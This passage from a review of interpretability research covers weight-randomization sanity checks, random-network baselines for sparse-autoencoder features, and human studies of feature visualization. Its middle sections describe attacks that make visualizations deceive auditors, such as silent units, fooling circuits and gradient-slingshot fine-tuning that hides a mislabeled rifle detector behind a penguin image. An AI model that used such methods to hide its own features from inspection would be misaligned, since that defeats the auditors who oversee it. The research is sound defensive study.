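*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes faults in the measurement itself. SSIM is close to zero whenever two maps vary independently, so a method that drew new random noise each time would get a nearly ideal score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their success in the test.

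Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive the probability that, under random weights, a group of small activations contributes more to a neuron than a group of large ones. If the groups have the same number of activations, the large activations are ten times the size of the small ones, and the large group's contribution is positive, this probability is at most about 3 percent. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomizing that layer may barely change the output, in which case the map should barely change either.

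Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by occlusion. They blurred the regions that a map marked as most important and measured how far the prediction fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation beat the gradient, reversing the earlier order. However, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that even for a linear model, the method that ranks best by occlusion depends on how the researcher removes pixels. Setting them to zero favors methods such as gradient × input, while adding uniform noise favors the plain gradient.

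All these critics accept in principle that an explanation of what a network learned must depend on its weights, so randomizing the weights still works as a yes-or-no test. How much the explanation changes is a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass. A failure is the strongest evidence against a method when the researcher has randomized every layer and has reason to expect a different map. The bone-age example meets the first condition but not clearly the second, because a random network may also respond to the outlines of bones. The derivation by Nie and colleagues is therefore better evidence against guided backpropagation than any similarity score.

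### Optimized inputs on untrained networks

A regularizer can make an optimized image look nearly the same whatever the network's weights, even when the search starts from noise and there is no photograph to show through. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the trained weights were 3 and −1, and the search without a smoothness penalty returned (3, −1). With random weights of 0.5 and 1.5, it returns (0.5, 1.5), so the test detects the change. With a smoothness penalty of 12 times the squared difference between the pixels, the search returns (1.04, 0.96) for the trained weights and (0.99, 1.01) for the random ones, so the images are almost identical although the weights are very different.

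A prior can also come from architecture alone. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, restored damaged images with a convolutional generator that had never seen a training set. The generator f starts with random weights θ and turns a random input z into a picture. To enlarge a small image y, the program searches for weights that minimize

`‖D(f(z; θ)) − y‖²`

where D shrinks the generated picture to the size of y. Many large pictures shrink to the same y, so the data cannot determine which one appears. The survey *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) puts the results about 1 decibel above bicubic enlargement, a standard formula for filling in pixels, and 2 decibels below networks trained for the task. One decibel corresponds to roughly a fifth less squared error. For noisy images the method also relies on stopping the search early, as *Theoretical Perspectives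 on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) notes, so part of the prior lies in the optimizer.

Ulyanov and colleagues then replaced the total variation penalty with an untrained generator when reconstructing images from a trained network's internal responses, and the images were much better. A researcher can therefore use a strong prior that was not learned from any photographs. But the untrained network generates the image in these experiments, while in ordinary feature visualization the network under study only scores it. An architecture that tends to produce natural-looking images does not necessarily give them high scores.

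*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) comes closer because it uses the random network to score images. It searched for images whose responses in a VGG network with random weights matched those of a reference texture. Matching only the lowest layer reproduced fine local structure, and adding higher layers reproduced larger arrangements. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) lists image reconstruction and style transfer as other tasks researchers have done with random weights.

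These searches try to match a reference image, so they don't show what input would maximize one unit of a random network. They are relevant to methods such as VITAL, described in the previous section, which also match a network's responses to reference photographs. The recognizable content in a picture from such a method might come from the references, even if the network had learned nothing. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of that content the references can produce without training.

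### Readable features in random transformers

In language models, searches often target a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the model's activations from a few active features at a time. Researchers commonly judge these features by automated interpretation. A language model describes a feature based on the text that activates it most, and then the same model or another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active.

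In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained token embeddings. A control kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so no token had a consistent identity.

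In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores differed more in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Many features from the random networks responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. The researchers computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose in later layers only in the trained models. Only those models had features that covered many different tokens and still fit their descriptions well.

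The control suggests that random networks score so well because they still map each token to a consistent pattern, which the autoencoder can pick out. The result shows that a good description of a feature is weak evidence of learned computation. It does not show that features from trained models are meaningless, a conclusion Heap and colleagues expressly reject.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. It kept each feature's direction close to its random starting value while training the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The average interpretation score was 0.88, against 0.90 with full training, and the features also did about as well at editing facts. But the directions could still learn a good deal, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values,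 which let them turn by up to 37 degrees. With fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. The closeness of the interpretation scores is a stronger criticism of that score as a measure than of autoencoders.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether reappearance across training runs is a better criterion. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Substrings came up in 38.9 percent of descriptions of features that almost never reappeared, compared with 11.3 percent for features that nearly always reappeared. Removing the unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers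 removed four times as many unstable features. A search aimed at an unstable feature may therefore reveal more about one run of the autoencoder than about the language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to many randomized networks and computes

`p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)`

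With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The result also depends on which score the test uses. Based on Heap and colleagues' evidence, a test using interpretation scores could easily miss a difference that a test using token entropy would detect.

### Training changes two things at once

Even a very small p shows only that the explanation depends on training, which gives the network both its mechanisms and the statistics of its data. The captioning network that associated birds with branches would pass, since a randomized copy would not be expected to favor branches. The test could not show whether the trained network recognizes birds, branches or both.

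Shuffling the labels is a more selective test, because the second network still learns from the same photographs. But it breaks the label "lawn mower"'s association with both mowers and grass, so the test can't show which one a unit responds to. To find out, a researcher would have to separate the two in the training data, for example by adding mowers on concrete and lawns without mowers, or vary them independently in test images and measure the unit's activation.

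## Networks built to mislead feature visualization, and a test for ordinary ones

Randomizing the weights tests whether a picture depends on training. But a picture that passes can still mislead if the unit responds to one thing in optimized images and another in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks with this property, then looked for signs of it in an unaltered network. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images.

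### A unit that detects feathers and shows a donut

The first altered network was Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. Each unit in its last layer stands for one ImageNet class, so the unit's intended meaning is known. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added four units, A, B, C and E, so that A responds to feathers in photographs while its optimized image shows a donut.

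Unit E is a classifier that looks at the input image. It outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a feature visualization search. The other three units compute

`B = max(0, D − kE)`

`C = max(0, F + kE − k)`

`A = B + C`

where k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. For example, let k = 100, D = 2 and F = 7. If the input is a photograph, E = 1, so B is 0, C is 7 and A is 7. If the same activations come from a search image, E = 0, so B is 2, C is 0 and A is 2. During a search, only a higher D can raise A, and the search therefore draws a donut.

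The classifier has to recognize search images at every stage, from the first noise to the finished picture. To train it, the researchers ran 35 searches for each of the 1,000 class units and saved 15 images from each search. They combined most of these with 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. A small network with six convolutional layers classified 99.49 percent of the test images correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues then copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer and gave each unit the picture of the unit 100 places away. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which its top prediction is correct, fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. They could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that stored a fixed image in its weights. The altered network also gave the same prediction as the original for 98.62 percent of images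 in NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

The donut correctly shows what raises A during a search, but it is wrong to assume that the same thing raises A in photographs. Weight randomization would not reveal this error, because the donut comes from D's trained weights and would disappear if those weights were randomized.

### Extra units that photographs never activate

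The second method needs no classifier, because optimized images usually excite a unit much more strongly than photographs do. In one layer of a ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added a second term to each unit's output y:

`Δy = max(0, r + b)`

Here r is the response of a new filter and b is a negative constant. The new filter combines the unit's original filter with a strong pattern orthogonal to it (their dot product is zero). The researchers set b low enough that Δy is zero on natural images, so they call the added units silent.

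Suppose that r never exceeds 10 on a photograph and that b is −10. The output is then unchanged for photographs, but a search image with r = 12 adds 2 to it. After that, strengthening the added pattern can raise the output most, so the pattern takes over the picture.

All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the search started from a photograph. It worked as well on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that cause errors. In that network, photographs and optimized images produced more similar activations, so the researchers based b on the 99th percentile of activations on photographs instead of the maximum. Accuracy fell from 63.924 to 63.784 percent.

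An auditor has some defenses against both methods. The auditor could notice the added parts by inspecting the architecture, and in the fooling circuit D and F keep their original pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a search that stops at a moderate activation might never switch on the silent units. But they expect attackers to adapt to any such fix, and they conclude that feature visualization is not reliable for auditing a model that someone else trained.

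### Attacks that leave the architecture unchanged

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed the most obvious clue by fine-tuning an existing network instead of adding parts to it. The attacker chooses a target image t and needs to know roughly where searches start. Fine-tuning then reshapes the unit's activation in a corridor between the starting region and the target, so that the gradient at any image x in the corridor points toward the target:

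`∇f(x) = γ(t − x)`

A gradient step of size ε multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − εγ. If εγ = 0.1, 22 steps reduce the distance to about a tenth of its starting value. A second term in the fine-tuning objective keeps the network's activations on natural images close to their original values. The proof that the search reaches the target covers only plain gradient ascent without a regularizer, so the evidence for other search methods comes from experiments.

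In one experiment, the researchers tried to make the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. They used a Fourier search with random transformations. The resulting picture had the dog's eyes, the fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the arrangement of the original photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 percent. Putting more weight on the manipulation brought the picture somewhat closer to the target by one measure, but accuracy dropped to 71.52 percent.

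Larger networks could be manipulated with less loss of accuracy. Among 16 image classifiers of different sizes, the smallest lost about 51 percentage points and the largest about 2.

Bareeva and colleagues also simulated an audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with deliberately wrong labels, so that it classified assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the picture of the model's rifle feature would have helped an auditor find the fault. After the attack, the picture resembled a penguin, although the feature still perfectly separated photographs of rifles from others.

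One proposed check is to look at which natural images activate the feature most. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 images were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, but a Dalmatian now ranked first. An auditor who sees a penguin in the optimized image and rifles in the top photographs has good reason to be suspicious. However, the check needs suitable test images, and it works because this attack was designed to preserve the network's behavior on natural images.

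Other attacks change which natural images excite a unit most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned networks to deceive people who interpret units through their most activating inputs. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both the top-ranked photographs and the optimized images at once. Their attack, ProxPulse, fine-tunes the network so that every image within a small distance of a chosen target strongly excites all the units in a layer. It reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, by less than 1 percentage point.

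ProxPulse is weaker evidence against feature visualization than this small loss suggests, because the units may have changed. The researchers ranked images by how strongly each unit responded to them, before and after the attack. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.746, so the units behaved much as before. In the fourth layer the correlation was −0.276, so a new picture of a unit there may correctly show that the unit now responds to something else.

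Nanfack and colleagues also found a partial defense, which was to prune the network down to the connections that mattered most for one attacked unit. With about 30 percent of the parameters left, the unit's optimized image again resembled the one from before the attack, which suggests that the attack had added only a small modification. But another attack, CircuitBreaker, changed which connections the pruning method ranked as important without much change in the network's accuracy. CircuitBreaker worked less well on several units at once.

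### Comparing paths through an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified Inception-V1 to test whether optimized images and photographs also take different paths through ordinary networks, which deliberate attacks cannot show. A good optimized image for the class "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, not only the cat output unit.

The researchers drew 10 classes at random and made 10 optimized images for each with the method of Olah and colleagues. They then compared the activations of these images with those of correctly classified photographs, layer by layer. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images put a layer's activations in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They scaled the result as

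`similarity = (r − floor) / (ceiling − floor)`

where r is the average correlation between a class's optimized images and its photographs. The ceiling is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and the floor is the average between photographs of different classes. If the ceiling were 0.50, the floor 0.30 and r 0.32, for example, the similarity would be 0.1.

Similarity stayed near zero for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza was. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the low values continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects. Two other measures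 of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would fail the test, since optimized images are unlike the training photographs. The researchers recomputed the ceiling and floor with photographs from NINCO and from ImageNet-V2, a newer set with the same classes as ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets were much more similar to each other than the optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. The degree of unfamiliarity in these photographs therefore cannot explain the result, but optimized images may be far more unfamiliar than anything in NINCO.

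The experiment is good evidence that these optimized images reach a high class score through unusual activations. Geirhos and colleagues go further and conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. But the ceiling includes everything that photographs of a class have in common. If a unit responds to lawn mowers and not to grass, an accurate picture would contain no grass and could fall short of the ceiling for that reason. The researchers themselves note the opposite error, in which a realistic picture of cows on grass could pass the test even if the unit responds only to grass.

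The location of a pattern may also affect the correlation. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions. Optimized images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame, while photographs usually show an object once. The two could therefore excite the same channels in different places and still have a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much location contributes to the low correlation.

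The experiment also covers only units in the last layer of one network. Geirhos and colleagues chose these units because each has a known class, so photographs of that class can be used for comparison. Researchers rely more on feature visualization for hidden units, whose meaning they don't know in advance. A similar test for a hidden unit could use the photographs that activate it most, but any bias in that selection would affect the result.

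### When a method passes

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the same test. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen unit. The search maximizes

`f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖`

where f is the unit's activation, x₀ is the original photograph and h gives the activations in an earlier layer. The search also applies the same random transformations to x and x₀ at each step.

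The resulting images passed the test easily. On average, their activations were closer to those of natural photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to each other. But the method starts from a photograph and penalizes changes to the activations in one layer, so the method's design partly accounts for this success. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the images moved away from natural paths toward those of ordinary feature visualization, which confirms that the penalty matters.

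Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" unit in a photograph of an iguana, the search added features of a bus, although the original photograph strongly inhibited that unit. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a map that hides changes in regions that had little influence on the unit in the original photograph.

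Görgün and colleagues made a narrower comparison for VITAL in 2025, using activations in the layer just before the output. Photographs of five dog breeds formed separate clusters. The VITAL images fell near the centers of the correct clusters, while the Fourier images gathered at a single point away from all the photographs. A ResNet-50 assigned the Fourier images generated from it to the intended class only 21 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for VITAL images. This suggests that the problem with older methods is not specific to Inception-V1.

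VITAL, however, explicitly matches the activations of real photographs, so its success in this comparison is also partly due to its design. The same would be true of EnergyDPS, the diffusion sampler of Zhou and colleagues, if its images passed the full test, because the diffusion model already favors natural-looking images. For methods with such strong priors, failing the test would be more informative than passing it.

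### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could solve the problem. They treated a unit as a function f from images to activations and assumed a perfect search, which returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activation values. They then asked how well someone could use these results to predict f(x) for another image x.

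A person who always guesses halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers prove that for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, another possible unit has the same two extreme images and activations, but the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range on some input.

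Two simple functions show why. Suppose that the input is a single number from 0 to 1, such as the brightness of a picture.

| Brightness x | f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) | f₂(x) = min(1, 2x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a search could return the same two pictures for both. But f₁ responds only to bright pictures, while f₂ responds fully to anything of medium brightness or above. At x = 0.5, any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. From those pictures alone, a person couldn't tell whether the activation there is closer to its maximum or its minimum. The problem remains if the flat stretches are given a tiny upward slope, which makes 0 and 1 the only extreme points and barely changes the other values.

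Knowing more about the function can help. If f never rises faster than 1 per unit of x, only the straight line f(x) = x fits both end points. The table shows how much we can deduce about f from its extremes under different assumptions.

| What is known about f | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is constant, or a straight line with one input | Every value |
| It is linear with several inputs | Every value in some cases, but not in general |
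| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Useful predictions only if the limit is small |
| It is convex, meaning that it never curves downward | Possibly better than the midpoint, but errors of a quarter of the range remain possible |
| It only rises or only falls, or consists of linear pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | Nothing better than the midpoint |

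The linear case shows that a regularizer can add information. Suppose a unit takes two pixels with values between 0 and 1. The function 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 depends mainly on the first pixel and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 mainly on the second, but both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). If the pixels can take any value and the search subtracts half the sum of their squares from the output, it returns each function's exact weights, (0.9, −0.1) for the first and (0.1, −0.9) for the second, as in the two-pixel example from the first section. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make such functions predictable, though this doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

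Showing more pictures would not remove the difficulty, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ near those peaks. The photographs that activate a unit most have the same limitation. They would pass the path test almost by definition, but they can still leave the unit's other responses undetermined.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is a worst-case result, which proves that every unit has a misleading counterpart but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. They leave open how likely this is, because answering that would require knowing which functions training tends to produce on realistic data.

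Experiments with people suggest that feature visualization is more informative for many units than it is in the worst case. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that people who saw optimized images could predict which photographs would excite a unit with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This does not contradict the theorem, because people's expectations may fit the units that training usually produces. But people cannot tell from the pictures whether a particular unit is one of them.

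The theorem suggests that units computing simpler functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people understood the pictures. Starting from strongly activating photographs, they ran a search and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People understood the pictures better for units whose gradient changed direction less at the start, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to the human score. The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

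They still recommend feature visualization for exploration, together with dataset examples, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

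## Whether optimized images help people predict what a unit does

If an optimized image explains a unit, people who have seen it should be better at forecasting the unit's responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, turns this idea into a measure:

`utility = P(correct forecast with the explanation) − P(correct forecast without it)`

Overlapping groups of researchers in Tübingen ran the main experiments of this kind on image classifiers. They compared optimized images with a simpler explanation, the photographs in the dataset that activate the unit most. People did not do clearly better with the optimized images in any of the experiments.

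### Choosing between two photographs

In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, Borowski and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked them to pick the one that strongly excites a unit of GoogLeNet. The other photograph gives the unit a very low activation. In two conditions, people also saw nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were optimized images made with the method of Olah and colleagues in one condition, and photographs from ImageNet in the other. In a third condition, people saw no reference images.

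Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images, 92 percent with photographs and close to the 50 percent expected by chance without references. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. The researchers deliberately made the task easy by using photographs with extreme activations, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

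In a second experiment, 23 people judged 80 units with different numbers of reference images. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73 percent for photographs and about 65 percent for optimized images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 91 percent for photographs and 72 percent for optimized images. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the 10 experts.

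The first experiment also included nine units chosen because their pictures looked easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units. So even if published pictures are unusually attractive, selecting them this way doesn't seem to greatly exaggerate how well pictures help people predict what a unit does.

### Hiding part of a photograph

People can succeed at this task by matching the general look of the images, without knowing which part of a photograph excites the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether people could predict how changing a photograph would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, covering part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it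 reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that produced the higher activation.

The experiment covered 18 units of GoogLeNet and five groups of 50 crowdworkers. Accuracy was 67 to 68 percent with optimized images. It was 66 to 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. People who saw no reference images still reached 60 percent.

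Part of that 60 percent probably came from guessing that the unit responds to the main object. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scored 63 percent, as did always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied region. The optimized images had a utility of only 7 or 8 points by the formula above, and people who saw them beat these simple rules by even less. Inattentive crowdworkers are unlikely to explain these small margins, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

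The same study repeated the earlier task of choosing between two photographs with 260 crowdworkers, half of whom saw each kind of reference.

| Task | People | Units | Optimized images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | 45 | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Two photographs, one reference | 23 | 80 | About 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Two photographs, nine high and nine low references | 23 | 80 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
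| Two photographs, crowdworkers | 260 | 9 | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Covered photographs, crowdworkers | 250 | 18 | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

The 19-point lead of photographs disappeared when the task changed to one with covered photographs, even though the 18 units in that experiment included all nine from the repeated experiment. But the task with covered photographs was a much less sensitive test. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, and the best references raised accuracy by only 7 or 8 points, so a modest difference between photographs and optimized images could have gone unnoticed.

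### What the comparison isolates

Within each experiment, only the reference images differ between conditions. The comparison therefore shows which references better help people predict how a unit responds to ImageNet photographs, but not which ones more accurately represent what causes the response.

Reference photographs have an advantage here because they come from the same dataset as the test photographs and share its correlations. Suppose a unit responds to lawn mowers, and grass appears in 90 percent of the photographs that excite it strongly but only 10 percent of those that excite it least. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit detects grass will pick the photograph with grass, guess if both or neither have any, and be right 90 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + ½(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90). If the test instead paired mowers on concrete with empty lawns, the same person would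 always be wrong.

Optimized images instead reflect the prior imposed on the search. An image might correctly isolate the mower, but the regularizer could make it look so unlike a photograph that people fail to recognize the mower in a real photograph. The optimized images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search when the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

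They considered the objection that the test favors photographs, and replied that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They added that if optimized images show more precisely what a unit responds to, as their advocates claim, the images should help with natural inputs too. This reply is convincing for anyone choosing a tool to predict responses to similar photographs. It is less convincing for anyone studying what causes a unit to respond, because a person can predict well from a detail that is only correlated with the cause.

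Covering parts of a photograph removes some of this advantage. In the lawn mower example, both copies show the same scene, and someone who thinks the unit detects grass may choose the copy with the mower covered. We would expect the near tie in that experiment if correlations explain much of the photographs' earlier lead, but the test's low sensitivity could also explain it.

### Larger and newer networks

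In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units from nine networks that differed in size, design and training data. The settings for optimized images had been tuned on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, so the researchers adjusted the length of the search and the weight of the diversity term for each unit to avoid putting the other networks at a disadvantage.

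With photographs as references, people were about 80 percent accurate for all nine networks, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and accuracy was slightly lower for the newest designs. The researchers made optimized images for seven of the networks, leaving out the two vision transformers because they had no method they trusted for those. For all seven, people did worse with optimized images than with photographs.

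Optimized images helped people predict what units do noticeably more in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks than in an ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs still helped far more. Since the search procedure was the same, some of the usual weakness of optimized images must come from the networks' sensitivity to patterns people can't interpret.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how extreme the test photographs were. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, paired with equally moderate ones from the low end. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were optimized, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. People therefore learn mainly about the extremes of a unit's range from both kinds of reference.

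People's confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy when they used optimized images. Their confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for two networks at most, compared with almost every network when they used photographs.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. People could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. The researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what excites it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer (46 people). In the 2023 study, people scored 83 percent for the ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, but relative to these baselines the transformer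 is ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

Elimination may also explain part of the gap between photographs and optimized images, if weakly activating photographs make it easier to rule out an answer. It cannot explain the whole gap, because photographs still led by about 8 points when people saw one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones.

Colin and colleagues then used two tasks in which people could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. People clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, people scored 86 on features from a transformer trained on labeled images and between 71 and 80 on features from four newer general-purpose models. They scored lowest on one of these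 four, DINOv2, but were most confident when describing its features. The results support the finding that newer models are not easier to interpret. They do not show whether optimized images help more than photographs, because everyone saw an optimized image made with MACO together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded.

Other recent experiments mostly compare ways of making optimized images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested 174 people using covered photographs and three networks, and found that accuracy depended on both the visualization method and the network. In a user study by Görgün and colleagues, people found VITAL images, which draw on reference photographs, easier to understand than other optimized images.

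Automated versions of the two-photograph task also exist, including one in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). Colin and colleagues describe a later version that replaces human judgments with a measure of how similar two images look, and its results agree with human results. Such a measure would probably favor photographs over optimized images as references, since photographs look more like the test images. None of this newer work changes the original ranking or tests it again.

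### Responses that the dataset never shows

All of these experiments test predictions about photographs, so they don't measure whether optimized images reveal responses that no photograph in the dataset produces. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that units often respond to things that natural images do not fully represent. An optimization search can combine colors, shapes and textures that never occur together in the dataset, so it can produce images that someone looking through the dataset would never find.

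For example, Geirhos and colleagues added silent units to a network, and the optimized images of those units correctly showed that the network would respond strongly to certain unusual patterns. This would not help anyone predict responses to photographs, but it could matter a great deal to someone checking whether an unusual input might trigger unwanted behavior.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) examines a model that predicts human brain activity. An image optimized for the model's version of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, produced about four times as strong a response there as a portrait photograph did. According to the study, this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used only one portrait and one line drawing, and a large collection of photographs might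 include some that produce stronger responses.

### One neuron, several meanings

Dataset examples can mislead people even about how a unit responds to ordinary inputs, because the pattern they seem to show may depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

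The researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons using four collections of text and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. To check how easily people see patterns, they had two annotators review each set of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions in the model's activations, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

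A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose BERT represents each sentence by two numbers instead of 768, and the neuron's activation is the first number. The most activating Quora sentences lie near (5, 9) and the most activating Wikipedia sentences near (5, −9), so the neuron responds equally to both groups. Sentences with similar numbers tend to have similar topics, so each group looks coherent. The topics differ between the groups because of the second number, which has no effect on the neuron. In BERT itself, a simple classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy, which suggests that they occupy different regions.

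Some relationships held across all the collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each fifth. In any one collection, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. For 1.9 percent of pairs, it did so in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce. BERT's neurons therefore have some consistent meaning, but their top examples in one collection are a poor guide to it.

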